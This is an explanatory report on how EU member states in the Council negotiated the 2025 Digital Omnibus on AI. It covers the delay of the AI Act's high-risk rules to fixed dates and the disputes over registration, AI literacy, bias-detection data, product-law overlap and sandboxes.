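# The Council of the EU and the Digital Omnibus on AI: how member states delayed and amended the AI Act

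## What did the Commission propose, and who in the Council negotiated it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. On 19 November 2025, when most of the Act did not yet apply, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI omnibus for short. An "omnibus" is one bill that changes several existing laws. To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate. (The European Council, where heads of state and government set the EU's political direction, is a different body.) The Council adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems,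 to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### The AI Act before the amendment

A company's obligations under the Act depend mostly on the purpose of its AI system. The Act originally banned eight uses outright, and the omnibus added a ninth. The original eight, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases.

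High-risk AI systems are legal, but their providers must meet detailed requirements on matters such as data governance, documentation and human oversight. There are two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III systems are standalone systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit. Annex I systems are part of products that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices or machines. Governments later argued about the two groups separately because the requirements had different start dates for each from the beginning, and because makers of Annex I products already have to follow other safety rules.

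Transparency duties are much lighter. For example, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and synthetic images should carry a mark that software can detect.

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. It places duties on the model's provider. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models, while national market surveillance authorities check most AI systems.

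The original timetable had four steps.

| Original date | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight bans; a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the rules for Annex III systems and the transparency duties |
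| 2 August 2027 | The rules for Annex I systems |

### Why the Commission reopened the Act

By November 2025 the first two dates had passed. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued that the later ones should change because the means of complying with the high-risk rules did not yet exist.

Technical standards were the largest gap. The Act sets general requirements, such as that a high-risk system must be robust and its training data suitable. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into concrete steps, and a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was still writing these standards in September 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials. Without the standards, a company can still comply, but it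 has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

Guidance was also missing. The Commission listed a dozen sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so it was responsible for this part of the delay. The remaining problem was that some member states had not yet named their national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems. In the final amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU accepted most of this diagnosis and wrote that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

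The evidence for the proposal came largely from consultation. The Commission received 718 responses to a first round in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. It estimated savings of between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This argument is odd, because the bill's first item was the start date of the Act's most demanding rules, and the Council's discussions soon produced several options for that date alone.

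The proposal was also part of a political programme older than the trouble with standards. In October 2024 the European Council asked the EU institutions to act on two reports about Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The leaders' Budapest declaration of November 2024 then called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission put forward ten omnibus packages after February 2025, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. The digital package was the seventh, which is why the Council's papers label it "Omnibus VII". Late standards explain why the Commission wanted a delay, but not most of the other amendments, which probably owe more to this programme.

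Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply once standards and other support were available, or at the latest by fixed dates. The proposal would move the AI literacy duty from companies to the Commission and member states, extend concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and stop requiring registration of systems used in high-risk areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk. It would also give the AI Office more systems to supervise, allow wider use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, and expand regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision.

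### How the Council works on a law

One member state holds the Council's Presidency for six months at a time and chairs most of its meetings. Denmark held it when the proposal arrived, and Cyprus took over on 1 January 2026. Officials from all 27 governments first go through the proposal in a preparatory group and send written comments. The Presidency then redrafts the proposal in response, and officials discuss this compromise text. They repeat the process until enough governments can accept the text.

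Council negotiations can take a long time, as they did for the original AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a progress report, describes a first partial compromise text from the Slovenian Presidency in November 2021, which covered only Articles 1 to 7. France took over in January 2022 and worked through Articles 8 to 85 in instalments over nine meetings up to May. This completed only the Council's first full compromise.

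Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies, sits above the preparatory groups. It settles issues that officials in those groups could not, and it can approve the Council's negotiating mandate, the position from which the Presidency bargains with Parliament. Ministers then take the formal decision. A law of this kind needs a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so no single government could veto the omnibus. Formal votes are rare at the lower levels. The Presidency instead listens to governments, estimates whether a majority exists and drafts accordingly, so their written comments are worth reading.

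Once the Council and Parliament each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in a trilogue to agree on a single text. Coreper then confirms the deal, and the Presidency writes to Parliament, promising that the Council will approve the text if Parliament adopts it as agreed. After Parliament votes, ministers approve the same text, usually as an "A" item, without debate. The omnibus followed this route. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a procedural note of 22 June, recommended that ministers approve it as an "A" item.

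### From the telecommunications working party to the Antici Group

The Council's telecommunications experts negotiated the original AI Act but not the omnibus. According to the 2022 progress report, the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society examined the Act for the Council. A summary by the news agency Agence Europe, *Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States on key issues*, reports that the same working party took stock of positions between trilogues in July 2023. It also received the September 2025 presentation on late standards. The omnibus papers carry the word TELECOM on their first page, so readers could wrongly assume that the working party negotiated the omnibus too.

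Those papers are addressed to a different body, though, and TELECOM is only one of several distribution codes that determine which officials receive a copy. The Danish Presidency's discussion paper for 15 December, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), was addressed to the Antici Group (Simplification), with distribution codes including TELECOM, DATAPROTECT and CYBER.

The Antici Group proper consists of the ambassadors' close aides, who prepare the ambassadors' meetings, known as Coreper 2. The simplification group is an offshoot, and its terms of reference are in the Council of the EU's *Antici Group on simplification* (2025), a draft mandate of 19 February 2025. All omnibus proposals go to the group, whatever their subject, so the Council did not need to make a special decision to send the AI omnibus there. The group also handles other proposals that Coreper identifies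 as mainly about simplification. It works under the General Affairs Council, usually a meeting of Europe ministers. Each government normally sends one permanent delegate and one expert on the subject under discussion. The group ceases to exist once the Council has adopted all the relevant proposals.

The Council's papers contain no direct evidence of whether the change of forum affected the result, so any answer is inference. The new setting plausibly favoured speed and a focus on costs. The permanent delegates dealt with many laws at once. The agenda for 21 November 2025, in the Council of the EU's *Meeting of the Antici Group (Simplification)* (2025), listed corporate sustainability reporting first and the digital proposals third. These delegates had less reason to defend the wording of the AI Act than officials who had spent years negotiating it. The political level also changed. Telecommunications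 files normally pass through the deputy ambassadors in Coreper 1, and telecommunications ministers adopted the Council's position on the original Act on 6 December 2022, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation*. For the omnibus, ambassadors endorsed the position themselves.

But the effect may have been small, because the second seat was there so that governments could bring an AI expert, in many cases perhaps the same person who attended the telecommunications working party. The group's mandate also told it to draw on such expertise. A simpler explanation for the speed is that, unless the law changed before 2 August 2026, the rules for Annex III systems would start to apply without the standards. The Danish Presidency gave this reason for holding a first exchange of views in December, while acknowledging that many governments were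 probably still analysing the proposal.

### From proposal to publication

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes the proposal |
| 21 November 2025 | The Commission presents it to the Antici Group (Simplification) |
| 1 December 2025 | The group meets; 14 member states then send written comments |
| 15 December 2025 | The group holds its first exchange of views on the delay |
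| 30 January 2026 | The group examines a compromise text from the Cyprus Presidency |
| 18 February and 9 March 2026 | Further meetings of the group |
| 13 March 2026 | Coreper agrees the Council's negotiating mandate |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 13 May 2026 | Coreper confirms the deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the text |
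| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of the two institutions sign it |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

The Council took less than four months to reach a mandate, compared with more than nineteen for the original Act, though the omnibus was a far smaller text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) collects the first batch of comments, which came from Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. France and Poland are not among them, but this was an early round with a deadline of 5 December, so their absence is weak evidence of their later positions.

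The trilogue stage was shorter, taking about six weeks from Parliament's amendments to the deal, but it overran. Mondaq reported that negotiators had expected to finish in late April but disagreed over Annex I products. The last session took nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), and ended early on Thursday 7 May, which is why some accounts date the deal to 6 May. In its final vote, Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 members, more than a quarter of those voting, abstaining, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

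Legal citations date the regulation to its signature on 8 July, not to its adoption by the Council. It entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley noted, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The transparency duties largely kept their original date, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Council did not agree its position on the companion proposal on data and privacy, a separate file, until 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

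## Why did member states choose fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules?

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules but set only the latest dates on which they could start, so companies would not have known the actual dates. The Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most of the governments that commented on the dates wanted certainty, and they accepted that the rules could no longer start earlier.

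### How the Commission's conditional delay would have worked

The delay covered Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. They contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of the companies that make or use them.

Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply six months after the Commission decided that adequate measures to support compliance were available for Annex III systems, and twelve months after such a decision for Annex I systems. These measures could be harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself if standards are missing. With or without a decision, the rules would apply to Annex III systems by 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems by 2 August 2028.

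If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules for Annex III systems would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before the latest possible date, and those for Annex I systems on 1 March 2028, five months before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for Annex III systems, because the latest date would have arrived before the six months were over. For Annex I systems, the cut-off was 2 August 2027.

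The mechanism made some sense because missing standards were the main reason for the delay, and the delay would end soon after they arrived. But a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice, and before that notice came it would have had to guess when to spend money on compliance. It was also unclear how much support would count as adequate. If half of the standards were ready, the Commission could have argued that this was enough or that it wasn't.

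### From four questions to two dates

Some governments had taken up the subject before the Commission published its proposal. Germany submitted a position paper almost four weeks beforehand, on 23 October 2025. According to the Danish Presidency's discussion paper, which the Council of the EU circulated on 10 December, the Commission, member states and European companies all wanted an extension.

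Denmark put four questions to governments for the meeting of 15 December:

1. Is there a need to extend the timelines at all?
2. Should the Commission's mechanism stay as proposed, stay but with a stronger role for member states or the AI Board in judging the support measures, or give way to a timeline that does not depend on those measures?
3. Are the proposed extensions the right length, too short or too long?
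4. Should Annex I and Annex III systems have different dates?

Governments could also propose another solution on the second and third questions. Denmark intended the answers to guide Cyprus, which would write the first compromise text.

That text, ready by 23 January 2026, removed the Commission's decision from the article and kept only the two latest dates. The Cyprus Presidency justified this in an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), by citing "legal certainty and predictability for the market". Since a Presidency drafts to win a majority, most governments had probably spoken against the mechanism in December.

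Cyprus could have compromised by choosing fixed dates between the earliest and latest possible under the Commission's proposal. It chose the latest dates, so the delay would be at least as long as under the proposal, and possibly longer. As under the proposal, the rules would start on those dates even if the Commission and the standards bodies had finished nothing.

### What governments wrote in February 2026

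Cyprus kept the fixed dates in its second compromise text and asked for written comments by 26 February. The Council of the EU collected replies from 21 governments in a working paper dated 5 March, which reflects officials' views at that time. Germany called its comments preliminary, and Estonia was still working on a national mandate.

| Government | Position on the high-risk dates |
|---|---|
| Austria | Keep the original dates for the rules and delay only the penalties |
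| Denmark | Fixed dates, with Commission guidance at least six months before the rules apply |
| Estonia | Fixed dates, with standards and guidelines ready before them |
| Germany | Fixed dates, 12 months later than the original ones for both groups |
| Hungary | Agrees with the new dates |
| Ireland | Fixed, predictable extensions |
| Sweden | Strongly supports the new dates |

France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain did not comment on the article that sets the dates. Poland and Spain objected forcefully to other parts of the text, so their silence probably means they could accept the article. Finland did not discuss the dates but wanted companies and public bodies to know well before August 2026 what would apply. It opposed adding new bans to the bill partly because they might slow its adoption.

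Germany wanted to delay the rules for Annex III systems by twelve months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months earlier than the date in the Presidency's compromise text. For Annex I systems, both proposals set the same date, 2 August 2028. Germany's proposal would also have kept the original one-year gap between the two groups, which the final law reduces to eight months. If the mechanism stayed, Germany wanted member states and the AI Board to help assess the support measures under clear criteria, because national authorities would be supervising most of the systems.

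Austria's proposal differed most from the others. The requirements would have applied on time, but authorities could not yet have imposed penalties for breaking them. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance or asked companies to correct problems. This would have protected people affected by AI systems earlier and spared companies fines for misreading rules that had no standards. But companies would still have had a legal duty without an agreed way to meet it, and a customer or a court might have held a breach against them. No other government asked for this for the high-risk rules in February.

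Denmark noticed that the bill would also delay the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, because that duty is in Article 6(5), within the part of the Act that the omnibus postponed. The guidelines had been due by 2 February 2026, and the Commission had missed that deadline. Denmark wanted them published at least six months before the rules applied. In the final regulation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU excluded Article 6(5) from the delay but did not set a new deadline for the guidelines.

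Estonia wanted a binding sentence requiring the Commission to provide standards, specifications and guidelines before the new dates. Instead it got a recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, saying that the Commission should ensure that support is in place "in due time". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, so the rules will start on the fixed dates whether or not the support is ready.

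### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems are exempt. Under Article 111 of the Act, a system first sold or put into use before the high-risk rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the omnibus moves to the new start dates.

For example, a company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, a month before the Annex III rules begin, can keep selling the same tool after that without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the final regulation, the exemption covers the type and model, not just copies already sold, so new customers can buy the tool too. If the company significantly changes the design in 2029, it must then comply in full, including a conformity assessment to check that the tool meets the requirements. A competitor that launches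 a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the first sale.

Under the original dates, the tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start. For products launched between August 2026 and December 2027, the delay can therefore last much longer than sixteen months. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update most commercial software often, and one update may well end the exemption. A tool that gets little maintenance could keep the exemption for many years.

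For high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Providers and deployers must comply by then, even if the design has not changed. This includes the hiring tool if its provider intended it for public authorities and a city's employment office uses it.

Spain wanted to extend the 2030 deadline to all existing high-risk systems. Its officials wrote that the exemption left systems that stay unchanged "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", and that private users should face the same deadline as public ones. They described the change as highly desirable but not a red line. The proposal was reasonable, because a hiring tool that wrongly rejects an applicant does the same harm whether the employer is public or private. No other government commented on this paragraph in February, and the final text leaves the exemption as Cyprus had drafted it.

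### The shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content

A separate dispute concerned the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Providers can meet it with a hidden watermark or metadata, for example. The duty kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by then until 2 February 2027 to comply. An image generator launched in June 2026 would therefore have had six extra months.

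The proposal met more resistance in February than the much longer delay for high-risk systems did. Poland called the original date its first priority and "a key red line". It argued that invisible marks are mainly useful to platforms, fact-checkers and regulators, who need them to find manipulated content at scale. It considered a gap especially risky in the current geopolitical and electoral situation. As a fallback, Poland proposed that the duty apply to existing systems from 2 November 2026, but that authorities not enforce it or impose penalties until 2 February 2027. Austria's proposal for the high-risk rules likewise set a later start date for penalties than for the duties themselves.

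Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also wanted to delete the grace period. Austria thought providers had had enough time. Belgium admitted that marking was technically difficult without guidelines, but considered the risk from deepfakes too serious to wait. Greece saw the transparency duties as among those that mattered most to citizens, given the AI systems then on the market. Spain supported Poland's date, though again not as a red line, and pointed to the danger for minors and other vulnerable people.

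Germany agreed that the marking rules were important for democracy but wanted more time for business uses. Its draft would have given systems intended exclusively for industrial applications until 2 August 2027 to comply. Germany argued that the code of practice on marking was late and that companies needed time to implement the requirement.

Poland and its four allies represent about a quarter of the EU's population, too little to block the bill on their own. But Parliament also wanted a shorter grace period and proposed 2 November 2026, the date in Poland's fallback. The final law gives existing systems until 2 December 2026, one month after Parliament's date and two months before the Commission's. That date has now passed, so the marking duty covers both old and new systems. Some of the missing help had arrived by then. The law firm Cobalt reported that the Commission had published guidelines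 on the transparency duties and that a voluntary code on marking existed.

### Was the delay justified?

The usual argument for postponing the high-risk rules, that companies could not comply without standards, is exaggerated for most Annex III systems. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring tool can assess the system itself. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. The final regulation makes a more modest claim, that keeping the original date would risk a significant increase in costs.

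Makers of Annex I products had a stronger case for more time. Some product laws let a manufacturer choose an assessment procedure based on harmonised standards, but that option is of little use until the standards for AI exist. Other laws depend on certification bodies, and Vera Lúcia Raposo pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that few such bodies can carry out assessments under all the relevant laws. Annex I systems still received the shorter extension, twelve months compared with sixteen, though their rules were already due to start a year later than those for other high-risk systems.

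Critics of the proposal saw the missing standards as a pretext. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" on the day the Commission published it (Euronews, 2025). That description does not fit the high-risk delay well, because small software firms and makers of industrial products also benefit from it.

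AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* gives a better version of the criticism, summarising a joint analysis by nine organisations including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights. The organisations argue that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening it. AI systems are already in use in workplaces, policing and migration, so a later start means more time without rules on risk management, documentation and human oversight. They also warn that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because companies can then treat the implementation period as a second chance to weaken the law.

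The first point is hard to dispute. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to a hiring tool, but they do not replace the full set of high-risk requirements, and Article 111 can leave some products permanently outside those requirements. The objection about responsibility is also fair, because the Commission had missed its own deadline for guidelines. But by early 2026 nobody could make up the lost time before August. The practical options were a delay, Austria's period without penalties, and full enforcement of rules that many companies would have struggled to interpret. Austria's option deserved more attention than it received, because it would have kept the duties in place while sparing companies fines.

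Raposo criticised the omnibus from nearly the opposite direction. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that its problems lie more in its design than its timing. A single set of standards has to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be of little use in another. Finishing the standards would not resolve this objection. She also expects that some providers will still be waiting for usable standards when the new dates arrive, and concludes that the EU mostly gained time.

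### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

The Commission requested the harmonised standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, one standard was available and the rest were still in development.

The finished standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented in July as the first to support the AI Act. It applies to all sectors and covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures that a provider of AI systems must set up and maintain. A hiring-software company can use it to organise its compliance work but still has no harmonised standards for other requirements, such as data quality and robustness.

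A finished standard also needs formal recognition before it gives companies a legal advantage. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard about three months later, on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for them to be recognised when the Annex III rules start, and companies would then have almost no time to apply them.

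The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Some of the guidance will come late as well. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. Denmark had wanted six months' notice for guidance on the high-risk rules. The amended Act gives companies more notice on combining the high-risk rules with product law, because it requires the Commission to publish those guidelines by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules start.

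With only one standard ready, the Commission would have struggled to declare its support adequate before June 2027. The rules for Annex III systems would therefore probably have applied from 2 December 2027 even under the conditional mechanism. The Council's fixed date may have added little delay while giving companies much earlier notice of when to be ready.

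## Which simplifications did member states accept, resist or add?

Governments mostly agreed on delaying the high-risk rules but were more divided on the rest of the bill. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their arguments, along with their views on the dates, from the February consultation. Some final provisions go well beyond the Council's drafts up to early March and probably came from the negotiations with Parliament.

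### Registering systems that providers exempt

Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system used in an Annex III area can avoid the high-risk requirements if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop the registration and keep the documentation, which authorities could ask to see.

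Authorities value the register because they can't ask for documents about a system they have never heard of. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and decides that it isn't high-risk because it only tidies up their format. If the company is wrong, it is selling a high-risk system without the safeguards, and nobody else has checked its decision. Germany wrote that without registration, authorities would not clearly know which potentially high-risk systems were in use. It also doubted that companies would save much, since a database entry takes little work compared with the assessment they must do anyway.

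The Cyprus Presidency restored registration in its first compromise text but shortened the form, as the Council of the EU explained in its January note. Providers would no longer have to summarise why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. Italy and Ireland welcomed the return of the register but objected to these cuts. Italy said that authorities needed the summary to decide which systems to investigate and in what order. Ireland wanted authorities to be able to see whether a system was in use in their country.

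France and Sweden wanted to return to the Commission's proposal to end registration. France considered the paperwork disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, but it mostly criticised the duty to document, which the Commission had kept. Sweden was more consistent because it wanted to abolish that duty too. Estonia agreed in principle with ending registration but worried that companies would use the exemption strategically, and suggested a simplified entry as one possible safeguard.

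The French and Swedish argument depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, which is what authorities need to check. The final regulation keeps registration in the shortened form. An authority can find the exempted systems in the database but must contact each provider to learn the reasons for the exemption, so Italy's criticism still applies.

### AI literacy

Article 4 originally required companies that make or use any AI system, even an office chatbot, to do their best to give staff sufficient knowledge of AI. The Commission wanted to drop this literacy duty and instead have governments and itself encourage companies to train their staff. It argued that one rule could not suit every company and that the duty burdened small firms in particular.

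Estonia and Slovenia objected. Estonia redrafted the article so that companies kept the duty and governments helped them meet it, with help that could take account of a company's size. Slovenia wrote that public support "should not substitute for clear and binding obligations". Belgium insisted on shared responsibility, and Poland wanted the Commission to provide training materials and funding, arguing that incentives for companies would not be enough.

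Germany thought the AI literacy duty had caused businesses too much uncertainty. It preferred practical guidelines, free online courses and a recital on the importance of AI literacy. Spain had no objection to the Commission's approach, while Sweden mainly wanted governments to be able to follow it within existing budgets.

The Presidency kept the shift to encouragement but added a paragraph on high-risk systems. The paragraph clarified that companies making or using these systems still had to ensure appropriate training, according to the Council of the European Union's explanatory note of 13 February, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Austria wanted to expand this reminder into a separate duty.

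The final law restored the duty on all companies in a weaker form. They must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An accountancy firm whose staff use a chatbot could probably comply by giving them a suitable short course, even if one employee learned little from it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Estonia and Slovenia therefore got much of what they wanted, although the Council's February draft had taken the opposite approach.

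### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems when the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

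The Commission proposed a new Article 4a that extended the exception to providers and users of all AI systems and models and lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The first compromise text, ready three days later, restored the "strictly necessary" standard, and the Council described the change as aligned with that opinion.

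The two data protection bodies had also asked for examples of AI systems that are not high-risk but could still harm people through bias. Ireland, the Netherlands and Belgium pressed for more detail in February, and the Presidency added examples in March. The example in the final law is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Bias in such a tool could keep some groups from using public services.

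Sweden wanted the lower standard back. It argued that the other safeguards were already strong and that undetected bias could harm people more than the processing would. For other systems, France objected to limiting the exception to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. It feared the limit would stop companies from looking for bias before it became serious. The concern is reasonable, but the exception covers biases that are likely to cause harm, so companies do not have to wait for harm to occur.

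Austria had a different objection, about who would enforce Article 4a. The AI Act relies on the EU's product safety system, in which authorities inspect goods and customs officers make random checks. Austria pointed out that the article could apply to almost all software, and that product inspectors would then have to supervise a data protection rule. It wanted the article enforced under the General Data Protection Regulation instead. The final article does not include this change.

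The final regulation keeps the "strictly necessary" standard for everyone who relies on the exception. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data it uses under the exception, keep that data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The delay does not cover this article, so companies can already use it to prepare for the high-risk rules.

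### Overlap with product law

The AI Act applies directly, alongside product law, to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU adds the Act's requirements to the laws for those products over time. Which section a product falls under therefore matters a lot to its manufacturer.

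The Commission's omnibus proposal dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and product laws mainly by changing procedure, for example by letting certification bodies apply once for approval under both. Germany wanted to go further and proposed a *lex specialis* rule, under which the more specific law takes priority. A manufacturer would meet a requirement of the AI Act if it complied with a provision of product law that had the same objective. Germany gave the example of a company that has to satisfy two slightly different sets of quality management rules for the same product.

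Spain supported the idea only where product law was at least as detailed as the AI Act. For example, a product law might require a manufacturer to manage risks without mentioning biased training data. The manufacturer could then argue under Germany's wording, but not under Spain's, that it had also met the AI Act's requirement on risk management.

Finland supported the Commission's proposal, made in a separate bill, to move medical devices from Section A to Section B. It preferred to write the AI requirements directly into the medical device regulations, because manufacturers would find them more easily there than in a separate implementing act. Finland also mentioned a proposal by the industry association Orgalim to move all of Section A. It said this could reduce administrative work, but that moving away from common rules for all sectors needed discussion.

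Instead of adopting Germany's rule, the Presidency proposed in its third compromise text to require the Commission to write guidance on complying with both sets of rules at the least cost, according to the Council of the European Union's explanatory note of 6 March, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). The question came back in the trilogue, where the dispute over Annex I delayed the deal. The final law includes the Commission's duty to write guidance and three larger changes.

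Machinery moves to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so a robot maker whose AI stops the arm when a worker comes too close will mainly follow the Machinery Regulation rather than both laws. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the rules for other Annex I systems start. If the Commission is late, the robot maker would have neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacements to follow.

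Medical devices and the other Section A products stay in Section A, but the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the AI Act where product law gives equivalent or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and requirements this covers, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. This is close to Germany's idea with a condition like Spain's, except that manufacturers cannot decide for themselves that the two laws are equivalent.

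The law also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a person caught in the doors would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times would not be, as long as a fault only made people wait longer.

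### Smaller firms and sandboxes

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. Only microenterprises, the smallest SMEs, could also use a simplified quality management system. The Commission proposed letting all SMEs use such a system and extending several other concessions to small mid-caps, companies that are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees.

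The concessions for smaller companies were the least disputed of the changes. Germany welcomed the extension to SMEs but was still examining whether each concession suited small mid-caps. The Presidency made one correction in February, restoring a condition that excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises from the simplified quality management system. The Council explained that, without this condition, a large group could have used a small subsidiary to avoid some of its obligations.

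Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines under the final law. For most breaches, the Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for banned uses of AI.

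Governments commented more on regulatory sandboxes, partly because they have to set them up. The original Act required each member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026. Hungary and Italy asked to move the deadline to 2 December 2027, when the Annex III rules start. Italy argued that authorities could not give companies useful advice in a sandbox while standards and guidelines were missing. The third compromise text adopted this date, but the final law sets 2 August 2027.

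A sandbox is most useful to a company that still has time to change its product. Under the Council's date, some sandboxes might have opened only on the day the rules began to apply. The final deadline, four months earlier, leaves a short period for testing, though probably too little for a company that finds a serious problem.

The Commission wanted national sandboxes to cooperate more across borders. Denmark and Germany opposed compulsory cooperation, and it remains optional. The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps.

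The Commission proposed voluntary agreements with interested member states for tests outside sandboxes, such as trials of self-driving cars on public roads. The Presidency considered this legally questionable because the law itself has to set the essential conditions for such tests. Under the final law, member states may allow the tests under national frameworks that meet those conditions, but must notify the Commission before putting a framework into practice.

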